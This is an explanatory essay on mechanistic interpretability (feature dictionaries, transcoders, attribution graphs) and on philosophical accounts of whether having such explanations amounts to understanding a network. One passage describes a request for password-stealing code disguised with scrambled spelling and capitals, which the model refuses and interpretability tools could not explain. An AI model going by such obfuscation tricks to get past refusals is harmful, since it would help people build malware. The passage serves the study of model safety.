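# When an explanation of a neural network exists but no person understands the network

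## Neural networks, features and graphs: what the explanations consist of

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. No programmer chooses the numbers it multiplies by. A training procedure sets them, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a finished network produces its outputs. Its researchers have produced dictionaries of the patterns a network detects and graphs of how those patterns combine into a particular answer. Whether someone who has such an explanation understands the network is a separate question, and people raised it before these dictionaries and graphs existed.

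Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, consider a network that recognises objects in pictures. Fewer than 100 lines of code define it, and students learn to read that code in an ordinary deep-learning course. The trained network also contains millions of numbers, which hold everything it needs to tell cats from dogs. A researcher can read them all, recompute any intermediate result and run any experiment. In that sense, the numbers and the elementary operations are a complete description of the network. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they know can explain how the network classifies a picture as a cat, except by pointing to the numbers.

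They wanted an "intermediate language" between the raw arithmetic and the finished answer, in which a person could state how the network works. They would count such a language as useful only if it let a programmer write a good image recogniser directly, without training. They were not hopeful, because they suspected that trained networks are hard to compress into anything short. Features and graphs are probably the most developed attempt so far to supply that language.

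### Weights, activations and layers

Training sets a network's *weights*, which are numbers that stay the same whatever the input. *Activations* are the numbers that the network computes from a particular input on the way to its output, so they change with every picture or sentence. A *neuron* is the smallest unit of this computation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. A layer's activations for one input form a list of numbers, which can also be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron. Nearly everything below depends on treating them as an arrow.

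Language models have some additional structure, described in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026). The model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and converts each one into a list of numbers, its embedding. That list passes through the layers as a running total, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its output. There are two kinds of layers. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, so that what the model computes at "plays" can depend on an earlier "Jordan". MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of neurons of the sort just described and work on one token at a time. At the end, the model converts the running total into a score, or *logit*, for every token that might come next. Because each layer only adds, the running total at any point is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all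 earlier layers, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains, so a researcher can separate it into those parts.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A layer often can't be explained by listing what each neuron responds to, because some neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When such a neuron is active, a reader cannot tell which of its patterns is present.

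The usual explanation for this is the *superposition hypothesis*, the idea that a network may benefit from representing far more patterns than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network kept more of them, in directions that were no longer perpendicular. This causes interference, because a strong feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours. But rare features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of noise.

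On this account, a *feature* is a direction in the network's internal activity that tends to be active when a particular concept or pattern is present. A single neuron takes part in many features because many of these directions have a component along its axis.

Training can produce neurons that respond to more than one pattern even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common patterns that never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron comes on for only the first pattern, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its average loss (the penalty that training reduces) is three quarters of ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron comes on for the first two patterns, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is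 ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two patterns.

Neurons can still be useful units of explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues traced the steps behind several behaviours through raw neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski report that neurons that seem to respond to a jumble of inputs across their whole range tend to respond to much more uniform inputs when they are most active. The case for features over neurons is weaker than it looked in 2023, but much of the field still works with features.

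### From neurons to a dictionary

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first to find these directions. Its encoder takes a layer's activations and computes a strength for each feature, and there are usually many times more features than neurons in the layer. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training rewards a sum close to the original activations and a small total strength. In practice, the second reward leaves most strengths at zero on any one input, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. The full set of learned features is the *dictionary*.

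Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as an equation that leaves nothing out. In slightly different letters:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + f_3\mathbf{d}_3 + \dots + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the layer's activation, a list of numbers. Each $f$ is the strength of one feature on this input, and each $\mathbf{d}$ is that feature's direction, an arrow of length one that stays the same for every input. The term $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset that does not matter much. The last term, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, is the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reproduce, and without it the equation would be only approximate.

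Take an invented layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three features, and set the offset to zero:

- academic citations, with direction (1, 0)
- Korean text, with direction (0, 1)
- HTTP requests, with direction (0.6, 0.8)

On some input the two neurons have activations 3.1 and 4.8, and the encoder computes strengths of 0, 1 and 5. The decoder then gives

$$0\times(1,0) + 1\times(0,1) + 5\times(0.6,0.8) = (3,5)$$

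and the error is (3.1, 4.8) − (3, 5) = (0.1, −0.2). Read neuron by neuron, this input is ambiguous, since the first neuron is active for citations and for HTTP requests, and the second for Korean text and for HTTP requests. Read by feature, it is an HTTP request with a little Korean in it.

The example also shows why the penalty on strengths is needed. Three directions in a two-dimensional space allow more than one recipe for the same point. For example, 3 parts citation and 5 parts Korean text also make exactly (3, 5). Both recipes reconstruct the point perfectly, but the penalty favors the one with strengths of 1 and 5, which add up to 6, over the one with strengths of 3 and 5, which add up to 8. Using a dictionary therefore means assuming that the recipe with the lower total strength is also the one that matches the network's workings. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks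 are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Labels

Training produces each feature as a numbered direction with no meaning attached. A person or an automated system then has to write a *label*, a short description of what the feature responds to.

Dunefsky and colleagues looked up which tokens would contribute most to one feature in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The top tokens were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, and they interpreted the feature as responding generally to Polish surnames. The label is sensible but only approximate, because *oglu* is a Turkish ending and *chenko* a Ukrainian one.

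In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) label features by hand when they study a particular answer. Features near the input are easy to label because many respond to one word or a few related words. Features near the output are also easy, because they raise the score of a particular next token and can be labelled "say X". Features in the middle are more abstract, and labelling one may mean examining the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and the other features it connects to.

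Nobody can do that for a whole dictionary, so language models write most of the labels. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* established the approach in 2023 by using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source pipeline for describing features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes the routine as giving a language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly, asking it for a short description, and then scoring the description by how well it predicts when the feature will be active in new text. There may therefore be labels that no person has read, for features that no person has looked at. Such labels are still part of the explanation, because an explanation is an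 object that exists whether or not anyone has understood it.

### Transcoders and replacement models

A dictionary of this kind describes the features present in a layer, but not how they give rise to the next layer's features. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames is active just before an MLP layer and some other feature is active just after it. The layer's neurons lie between the two features. Each neuron has its own nonlinear function, and a typical feature involves a great many neurons. A researcher can measure how much the first feature influences the second in a given sentence, but Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the measurement holds only for that sentence. In another sentence, an English surname might have the same effect, or a Polish one might have none.

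Their remedy is the *transcoder*. A sparse autoencoder takes in a layer's activations and returns the same activations, as nearly as it can. A transcoder takes in what goes into an MLP layer and returns what comes out of it, so it imitates the layer's work, using a larger number of sparsely active features. The direct contribution of one feature to a later one at the same token then becomes a simple product: the strength of the first feature on this input, times a number that is the same for every input. (Some of these features are barely new. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features, especially in later layers, closely match single neurons.)

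Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replace the network's MLP neurons with these features, which imitate them, to get a *replacement model*. The imitation is imperfect, and its errors compound from layer to layer. So for a given prompt they build a *local* replacement model, adding back the transcoder's exact error on that prompt at every layer. They also freeze the attention patterns (which token takes information from which) and certain scaling factors at their values in the original network.

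The local model now reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, but only because its builders added error terms to supply what it missed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for that input, because the error terms differ from input to input. Ameisen and colleagues warn that identical outputs do not guarantee identical mechanisms.

### Attribution graphs

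An *attribution graph* shows how the local replacement model processes one prompt. Its nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features (each at a particular token), the reconstruction errors, and the logits of possible next tokens. Each edge runs from an earlier node to a later one and has a value, which is the first node's direct contribution to the second. If a feature has strength 5 and its connection to a later feature has weight 0.4, the edge between them has a value of 2. Because the method freezes everything nonlinear between features, contributions add up, and the sum of a feature's incoming edges accounts for how active it is once that sum passes a threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. They mark where something outside the dictionary influenced the answer, and the graph can't trace that influence further back.

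Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, completing the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". One path in the graph leads from Dallas to features for Texas, and then to features that promote "Austin". Other paths go directly from Dallas to Austin. The model uses the two-step route and the shortcut at the same time, which nobody could have learned from its answer alone.

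A full graph is too large to inspect, so researchers first remove the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output, a step known as *pruning*, and then group the remaining nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model an invented name and the start of its acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and the three features feed the same later nodes, so the researchers drew them as one *supernode*. To test such a diagram, researchers return to the original network, suppress the features in one supernode, and check whether later features and the output change as expected from the edges.

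Each graph covers a single run. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an execution trace because it can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes *x* + *y*. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph also shows which information moved from one token to another, but not why. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, extends the method to attention.

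Real dictionaries and graphs have errors and gaps, some of them serious. Suppose, though, that they had no gaps or reconstruction error, that every label was correct, and that every edge accurately recorded what happens in the network. They would help a reader far more than a list of weights, because their parts would mean something. But the weights were also accurate and complete, and Lillicrap and Kording still could not tell from them how a network recognises a cat. What more than an accurate dictionary or graph does a person need to understand the network?

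## Having an explanation and understanding it

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what a person needs, beyond a correct explanation, to understand something. Their examples are usually planets, tides and gases. They disagree partly about what the word "explanation" means.

### Where an explanation is

Wesley Salmon and Carl Craver defended the *ontic* view that an explanation is part of the world. The moon's gravity acting on the sea explains the tides, and did so before there was anyone to work it out. On *epistemic* views, an explanation must be something a mind can use, such as an argument, a model or an answer to a question. Philosophers disagree less about where understanding is found. As de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) point out, a theory can explain a phenomenon, but understanding involves a thinking subject, typically a scientist.

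Mechanistic interpretability leans towards the ontic view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include ontic explanations in their definition of the field. They hold that a trained network already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour, namely its computations over the representations it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the network's outputs is not enough. An explanation could meet this standard even if nobody had read it.

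In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is one right way to write down an explanation of a network, as there should be if the explanation is already in the network. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one of these levels as the true one. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which depends partly on what someone wants to do with the network.

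Dictionaries and graphs don't fit either view neatly. They only describe the mechanism, but they exist on a disk whether or not anyone reads them. The ontic view allows for a correct explanation that nobody has understood. Most epistemic views do too, because they require only that a mind could use the explanation. The dispute therefore doesn't have to be settled here.

### Four accounts of understanding

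In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) proposes the "simple view" that a person understands why something happens if and only if they *grasp* a correct explanation of it. On this view, a young-earth creationist with a detailed story about a flood carving the Grand Canyon does not understand how the canyon formed, because the story is false. Knowing a correct explanation is not enough to grasp it. Suppose someone knows Newton's laws and has it on good authority that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but can't see how the derivation goes. They know every part of the explanation and know that the parts fit together, yet Strevens says they do not understand Kepler's laws.

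Kareem Khalifa holds a similar view but builds it on knowledge. In *EMU Defended*, he argues that philosophical ideas about how people know scientific explanations already capture everything philosophically relevant about scientific understanding. Strevens asks for more than knowledge because of the Kepler example. He left "grasp" largely unanalysed in 2013, but *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024) proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it reliably and across a wide range. They may use instruments but not help from other people, so someone who can pick out trilobites only because the specimens have labels does not grasp what a trilobite is.

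*Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) summarises Henk de Regt's criterion of *intelligibility*, by which scientists understand a theory in a given context if they can reason qualitatively about its consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands the kinetic theory of gases can say, without computing anything, that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure because faster molecules hit the walls harder. Whether a person can do this depends on their skills as well as on the theory, so a graph that is intelligible to an interpretability researcher may be unintelligible to a doctor.

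Petri Ylikoski, who later developed the idea with Jaakko Kuorikoski, treats understanding as an ability to answer what-if questions. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) says that it consists of knowing what depends on what, which lets a person infer what would happen if things were different. People can show that they understand a thing by controlling or repairing it, anticipating its behaviour, or explaining it to others, and scientists must be able to explain it. The wider the range of what-if questions they can answer, the deeper their understanding. Ylikoski thinks that a mental model may well give people the ability to answer such questions, but that others judge the model by what the person can do. Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, gives the mental model a larger role, but he also thinks that people come to understand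 by drawing inferences from the explanations they receive.

Strevens resists treating understanding as an active skill. He says people can understand the tides without being able to construct an explanation of them from gravitational physics. But he does require them to see how the tides follow from the explanation once they have it, so he disagrees with Ylikoski less than it first appears.

The last account ties understanding to compression. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) argues that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. For example, a logician remembers a few basic facts and some general know-how, and uses them to rebuild a thirty-step proof when she needs it instead of memorizing the whole proof.

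Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, put compression in formal terms. Let $D$ be some data, $M$ a model of it, and $L$ the number of bits needed to write something down. The model compresses the data if

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

where $L(D \mid M)$ is the cost of recording whatever the model fails to predict. If the data is "AB" five hundred times over, the rule "repeat AB" is very short and leaves almost nothing else to record. A random string has no such rule. But Queloz and Beckmann don't think that compression *is* understanding. Understanding, for them, is having a mental model that captures how the parts of a subject are related. Such a model makes the subject more predictable, and what a person can predict does not need separate storage.

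The obvious objection is that a program can make a zip file without understanding anything. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program does pick up some structure, such as repeated strings and common symbols, but not the structure of what the text is about. Their other example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets, which Kepler compressed into three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed the records by writing them in shorthand, but that would exploit patterns in Brahe's notation and wouldn't help predict where Venus will be. So one should ask which structure a compression exploits.

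This is a good reply, but it means that the amount of compression no longer determines whether someone understands the network, because understanding now depends on which structure they have captured. For example, a zipped weights file is smaller than the original, but nobody learns from it how the network recognises a cat.

### The same four people on each account

Suppose four people want to understand why a language model completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with "Austin". The first has the weights file. The second has memorised a correct explanation. The third has a lookup table of the model's output for every possible input. The fourth can run the model but knows nothing about its internal workings. The table below shows whether each person understands the model according to each of the four accounts.

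| | Grasp | Intelligibility | What-if inference | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the weights file | No | No | No | No |
| Recites an explanation | Very little | No | Hardly | No |
| Has the full input–output table | No | No | Partly: changed inputs only | No |
| Can only run the model | No | No | Partly, if the computer's answers count | Only if the computer's work counts |

On the ontic view, the owner of the weights file has everything that explains the answer "Austin". She may even grasp the parts, since she knows what a weight is and how to multiply. But Strevens also requires a grasp of how the parts fit together, and she can't see how these numbers lead to "Austin". An account that required only knowledge would struggle to exclude her, because she knows the numbers and can know on good authority that they produce the answer, which makes her much like the person who took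 Kepler's laws on trust.

She also fails de Regt's test, because she can tell nothing about the model's behaviour without calculating. This is partly because the network is so large, and she might pass with a network of five weights. She can't answer what-if questions either. Her file doesn't compress the network, since it is a copy of it, although training did compress regularities in text into the network. Queloz and Beckmann say that many deep learning systems achieve "opaque understanding", meaning strong prediction from a model too complex to communicate. But if that is understanding, it is the network's understanding of text, and she still does not understand the network.

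Wilkenfeld knew a graduate student who memorised an entire soundness proof in logic so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. The student would have been lost if he had forgotten even a fairly trivial step. Strevens imagines a biology student who can repeat a definition but can't use it in a problem set, and he credits such students with only a little grasp.

Someone who only recites the explanation can name both the two-step route through the Texas features and the direct paths from Dallas to "Austin". Someone who understood it could also predict what would happen if a researcher suppressed the Texas features. They would expect "Austin" to lose the support of the two-step route but keep that of the direct paths, so the model might still give the same answer. The person reciting doesn't work this out, even though the explanation contains the information needed to do so.

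No one could make a table listing a real language model's output for every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> prompts of just ten tokens. For a very small network, though, someone could make such a table and use it to predict every output perfectly.

On Strevens's account she still does not understand the model, because the table contains no explanation to grasp. The table also fails as compression. If it is her model of the network's behaviour, $L(D \mid M)$ is zero because the table leaves nothing unpredicted, but $L(M)$ is as large as $L(D)$, so the total description is no shorter. De Regt's criterion is slightly harder to apply, because she does answer without calculating. However, she does so by looking up a row, not by reasoning from anything.

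She is the hardest case for the what-if account. If asked what the model would output if the prompt mentioned Houston instead of Dallas, she finds the right row. Ylikoski allows this ability to have various sources as long as the performance is correct, so she seems to qualify. But she can't answer questions about changes inside the network, such as the one about the Texas features. Ylikoski also warns against equating understanding with the ability to predict, and in science he wants people to be able to state the underlying principles. So she may have a thin understanding of what the model does, but not of how it does it.

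A person who can only run the model is in much the same position, except that the computer produces each answer on request. It is hard to call this inference. Similarly, someone can find out how high Friday's tide is by waiting until Friday and looking, without understanding tides.

The model's weights and code fit on an ordinary disk and can generate every row of that impossible table. Despite this enormous compression, this person doesn't understand the model under Wilkenfeld's account or Queloz and Beckmann's. Wilkenfeld treats understanding as a cognitive state of persons, so the compact representation has to be one that a person can use mentally. If his formula applied to equipment, this person would understand the model extremely well. Queloz and Beckmann require a mental model, which this person lacks.

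### Why a dictionary or graph is not yet understanding

These cases support a more general argument about dictionaries and graphs. It has four premises, and each is open to a serious objection.

*A dictionary or graph can be correct and complete without anyone having understood it.* Language models already write labels that perhaps no person has read. Someone with a strict epistemic view could object that an unread file explains nothing. Queloz and Beckmann come close to this view when they treat explanation as primarily an act of communication, in which one person tries to pass a mental model to another. Accepting the objection strengthens the argument, because if an unread dictionary is not even an explanation, its owner is further from understanding the network than they seemed.

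*Understanding is a state or ability of whoever understands.* The objection is that what understands need not be a person alone. Ylikoski stresses that scientists think with diagrams, instruments and other external aids, and that these may be more distinctive of science than any special mental model. A researcher with a graph open on her screen might therefore understand a network that she couldn't understand without it. This seems right, but it requires a researcher who consults the graph and knows how to get answers from it. Groups of people and proof-checking programs raise the same issue on a larger scale.

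*A person can have a correct explanation, and know that it is correct, without understanding it.* The evidence so far comes from weights files and students who parrot explanations. Dictionaries seem different because their features have labels in plain language. A person who reads the label "Polish surnames" immediately learns something they could not have learned from a list of weights.

People who only read a feature's label learn something, but less than it seems. Strevens describes the "scanners" whom physics laboratories hired after the war to sort photographs of particle collisions. They typically had no background in physics, and a good scanner could reliably pick out the traces of protons with very little idea what a proton was. Strevens does not count this skill towards grasp, because the scanners depended on physicists to prepare the photographs. Someone who only reads labels can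 do even less than the scanners, who at least recognised the pattern for themselves. To show a grasp of the feature, the reader would have to tell whether it would be active on new, unlabelled text. For the Polish surnames feature, that includes knowing that it responds to the Turkish ending *oglu*.

A more damaging objection is that understanding comes in degrees. Strevens says both explanations and people's grasp of them can be better or worse. Ylikoski says the depth of a person's understanding depends on the range of questions they can answer. Wilkenfeld's account is comparative. He grants that his six-year-old daughter has some understanding of why he is late when he tells her a meeting ran long, even though his spouse, who has sat through such meetings, understands it better. By the same reasoning, part of a good explanation should give a person part of the understanding, and the argument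 would show only that owners of dictionaries lack *full* understanding.

The objection is correct, and the conclusion has to allow for it. Somebody who has followed one path through an attribution graph does understand something about the model, but only the part they have grasped counts as understood. Understanding also doesn't grow in proportion to the amount read. Suppose someone has read only the path from Dallas through Texas to "Austin". Everything they have read is true, and it seems to prepare them to say what happens if a researcher suppresses the Texas features. But they will probably answer, wrongly, that "Austin" disappears, because they don't know about the direct paths. Reading the rest would let them answer more questions and would change some of the answers they already had.

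*Making an explanation more accurate or complete does not by itself produce understanding.* Better explanations do help, though, without any change in the reader. Kepler's laws leave out details that two decades of observations contain, but they are easier to understand because they are short and a person can reason with them.

Being short doesn't make an explanation understandable either. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of the Sheffer stroke, a logical symbol (↑) meaning "not both". Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and all the other usual connectives with it, and can derive the logic of *Principia Mathematica* from a single axiom written in it. But "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer statements quickly become unreadable. An accurate, complete and very short explanation of a network could still be useless to people if it isn't in a form that some reader can work with,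 and a large network may not have an explanation in such a form.

If the premises hold, having a dictionary or graph is not the same as understanding the network. The dictionary or graph is still necessary, because on Strevens's view, understanding why a network behaves as it does requires grasping a correct explanation, and somebody has to produce that explanation first.

### The feeling of having understood

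People can feel that they understand something much better than they do. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, observes that scientists and laypeople alike take this feeling as a sign that an explanation is correct. Ylikoski describes experiments by Leonid Rozenblit, Frank Keil and others that show how unreliable it is. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood various devices and systems. They then explained in detail how these worked, answered diagnostic questions and read an expert's explanation, and after each step they rated their initial knowledge again. The ratings fell sharply, and many participants were shocked by how little they had known. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately, so the illusion mainly concerns explanations. Keil suspects that people confuse what they can read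 off an object in front of them with what they remember, and that insight into what a part does makes them think they also know how it works. Both mistakes seem easy to make with an attribution graph, which stays on the screen and groups many features under one name. Ylikoski argues that scientists are prone to the illusion too, but he presents this as a hypothesis and has no experiments on scientists to support it. A researcher's report that a graph makes sense to her is weak evidence that she understands the model. It would be better to ask her to predict, before anyone runs the model, what it will do when someone changes the prompt or suppresses one of the supernodes.

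## Dictionaries with millions of features

The invented dictionary had three features, one each for citations, Korean text and HTTP requests. The dictionaries that researchers train on large language models have millions of features, and no one checks most of them. Anyone learning about a network from such a dictionary has to know how much of the network it leaves out and how far to trust its labels.

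### What the large dictionaries contain and miss

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the medium-sized model of the AI company Anthropic. All three describe the residual stream at a single point, halfway through the model. The largest has 33,554,432 features. On an average token, fewer than 300 of them are active, or less than one in 100,000.

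Some of these features are abstract. One, which nobody specified in advance, is active on mistakes in computer code, such as a misspelled variable name or a division by zero. It is active on such mistakes in several programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English.

Many of the other features do nothing, as far as anyone can tell. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was not active even once in a sample of ten million tokens. The share of dead features rose steeply with the size of the dictionary:

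| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining (approx.) | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

A few of the dead features may be very rare, since a concept that comes up once in fifty million tokens would probably not appear in the sample. Still, the dictionary effectively has about 12 million features, not 34 million.

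The dictionary also has gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. To search for a concept, they gave the model a phrase that named it and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet then wrote a label for each feature, and a person judged whether any label identified the concept. A borough might count as missing because its feature ranked below the top five or because Sonnet labelled it badly.

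Most of the gaps are probably real, though, because they follow a pattern. The more often a concept appears in the training text, the more likely it is to have its own feature. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, and a concept had an even chance of having one if it appeared roughly once in 12 million tokens. The same relationship held in the two smaller dictionaries. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features for the same chance. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. Finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more computing than training Sonnet did.

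A dictionary can represent a concept that has no feature of its own through a combination of other features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York state together identify New York City. But a reader who looks up "New York City" won't find it, and has to know which features to combine.

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues trained a dictionary of similar size, with 30 million features, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. These features are spread over all the model's layers, so each layer has far fewer than the one layer of Sonnet. On average, 235 features are active per token. The reconstruction error is 21.7%, so by this measure the dictionary does not reproduce more than a fifth of the MLP layers' output.

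It is hard to tell from a percentage how much the missing part matters. Ameisen and colleagues measured the effect more directly in a small 18-layer model, whose dictionary of 10 million features has an error of only 11.5%. When they ran its replacement model without adding the errors back in, the most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers had left out those on which the original model was very confident.

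The errors also aren't spread evenly over inputs. In one example, someone uses scrambled spelling and capitals to disguise a request for a program that steals passwords, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. On the scrambled words, nearly all the activity that Ameisen and colleagues could trace was reconstruction error, so they couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. They were not surprised, because the dictionary had been trained on more normal text. But people who worry about a model's safety are often interested in this kind of strange prompt.

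### How a language model writes and scores a label

Language models write most labels, based on the passages in which each feature is most active, and also grade them. To grade a label, researchers give it to a language model, either the one that wrote it or another, along with new passages but not the feature's activity on them. The model predicts where the feature is active, and the accuracy of its predictions is the label's score.

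*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of the prediction task. In *simulation*, the second model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use easier tasks. In *detection*, the model only has to pick out the passages in which the feature is active on at least one token. In *fuzzing*, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether those are the tokens on which the feature is active.

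A high score shows that the label is good enough to separate passages in which the feature is active from passages in which it is not. This is weaker evidence for the label if the inactive passages are random pieces of text, because a badly wrong label can then still score well.

An error by Ameisen and colleagues shows how a wrong label can score well. One of the features they studied is active when a model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They mistook it for a feature for sums that end in 5, because they had looked only at texts in which it was active, and in those texts an answer ending in 5 came next. Suppose a language model had written that label, and a second model had to use it to sort fifty passages in which the feature was active from fifty random ones. Every such sum ends in 5, and random passages rarely contain sums, so the wrong label would get a nearly perfect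 score.

Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 1,000 end in 5, but only 200 of those add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, in either order. The label would be wrong about the other 800. Ameisen and colleagues noticed their mistake because they could check the feature on every sum. No one can list every request that a model might refuse, and the researchers expected labels to be much worse for "dozens of gradations of refusal features". They also found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones.

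A label's score also depends on the type of test. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests in which a model uses the label to recognise passages that activate the feature are lenient towards labels that are slightly too broad. Researchers can also have a model write new passages from the label and check whether they activate the feature, but this test is lenient towards labels that are slightly too narrow. Doing well on both kinds of test makes a label much more trustworthy than doing well on only one.

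Labels also depend on which passages the labelling model sees. Boggust and colleagues had a model label the same features of GPT-2 five times, with a different sample of passages each time. With one common way of prompting for labels in ordinary English, the model never produced the same label twice, and with another the labels were identical 12% of the time. Many of the different labels may have meant the same thing, but a reader who finds "the word Advertisement" in one place and "advertisement markers" in another has to work out whether these are two features or one.

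Another weakness is that labels usually describe a feature at its strongest. Sonnet's best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and nearly all the passages in which it is most active mention the bridge. When it is less active, the passage may be about another San Francisco landmark or a similar bridge elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues reply that strong activity has the most effect on what the model does. That seems reasonable, but the label is still a poor guide to the feature when it is weakly active.

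None of these scores measures what the feature *does*. To find that out, researchers have to change the feature and watch the output. When Templeton and colleagues raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence for the label, because the label came from passages about the bridge and the experiment used an unrelated prompt. But the feature never reaches that strength in normal use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an experiment of this general kind can show that a component affects a behaviour without showing what role it plays in it.

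### High scores for networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether label scores can be used to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each model they made copies with random weights, trained sparse autoencoders on the originals and the copies, and had a language model label and score 100 features from each autoencoder. In many cases the scores for the trained and random networks were about the same. For the largest model, their results overlapped.

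In a further condition, the researchers used the trained network but replaced every token's embedding with new random noise each time the token appeared. The network then had no information about the text, and the scores fell almost to chance, so the test was not simply too easy.

Features of a random network probably get good labels because much of the structure is already in the text. Any particular word is rare, and even a random network processes it consistently each time it appears. The autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for that word, and a label that names the word will be correct. Heap and colleagues found some support for this when they measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one token or a handful. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens,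 as expected if they represent something more abstract. They also ran small experiments in which random networks preserved or even increased the sparsity of their input, but they did not determine which effect explains the scores.

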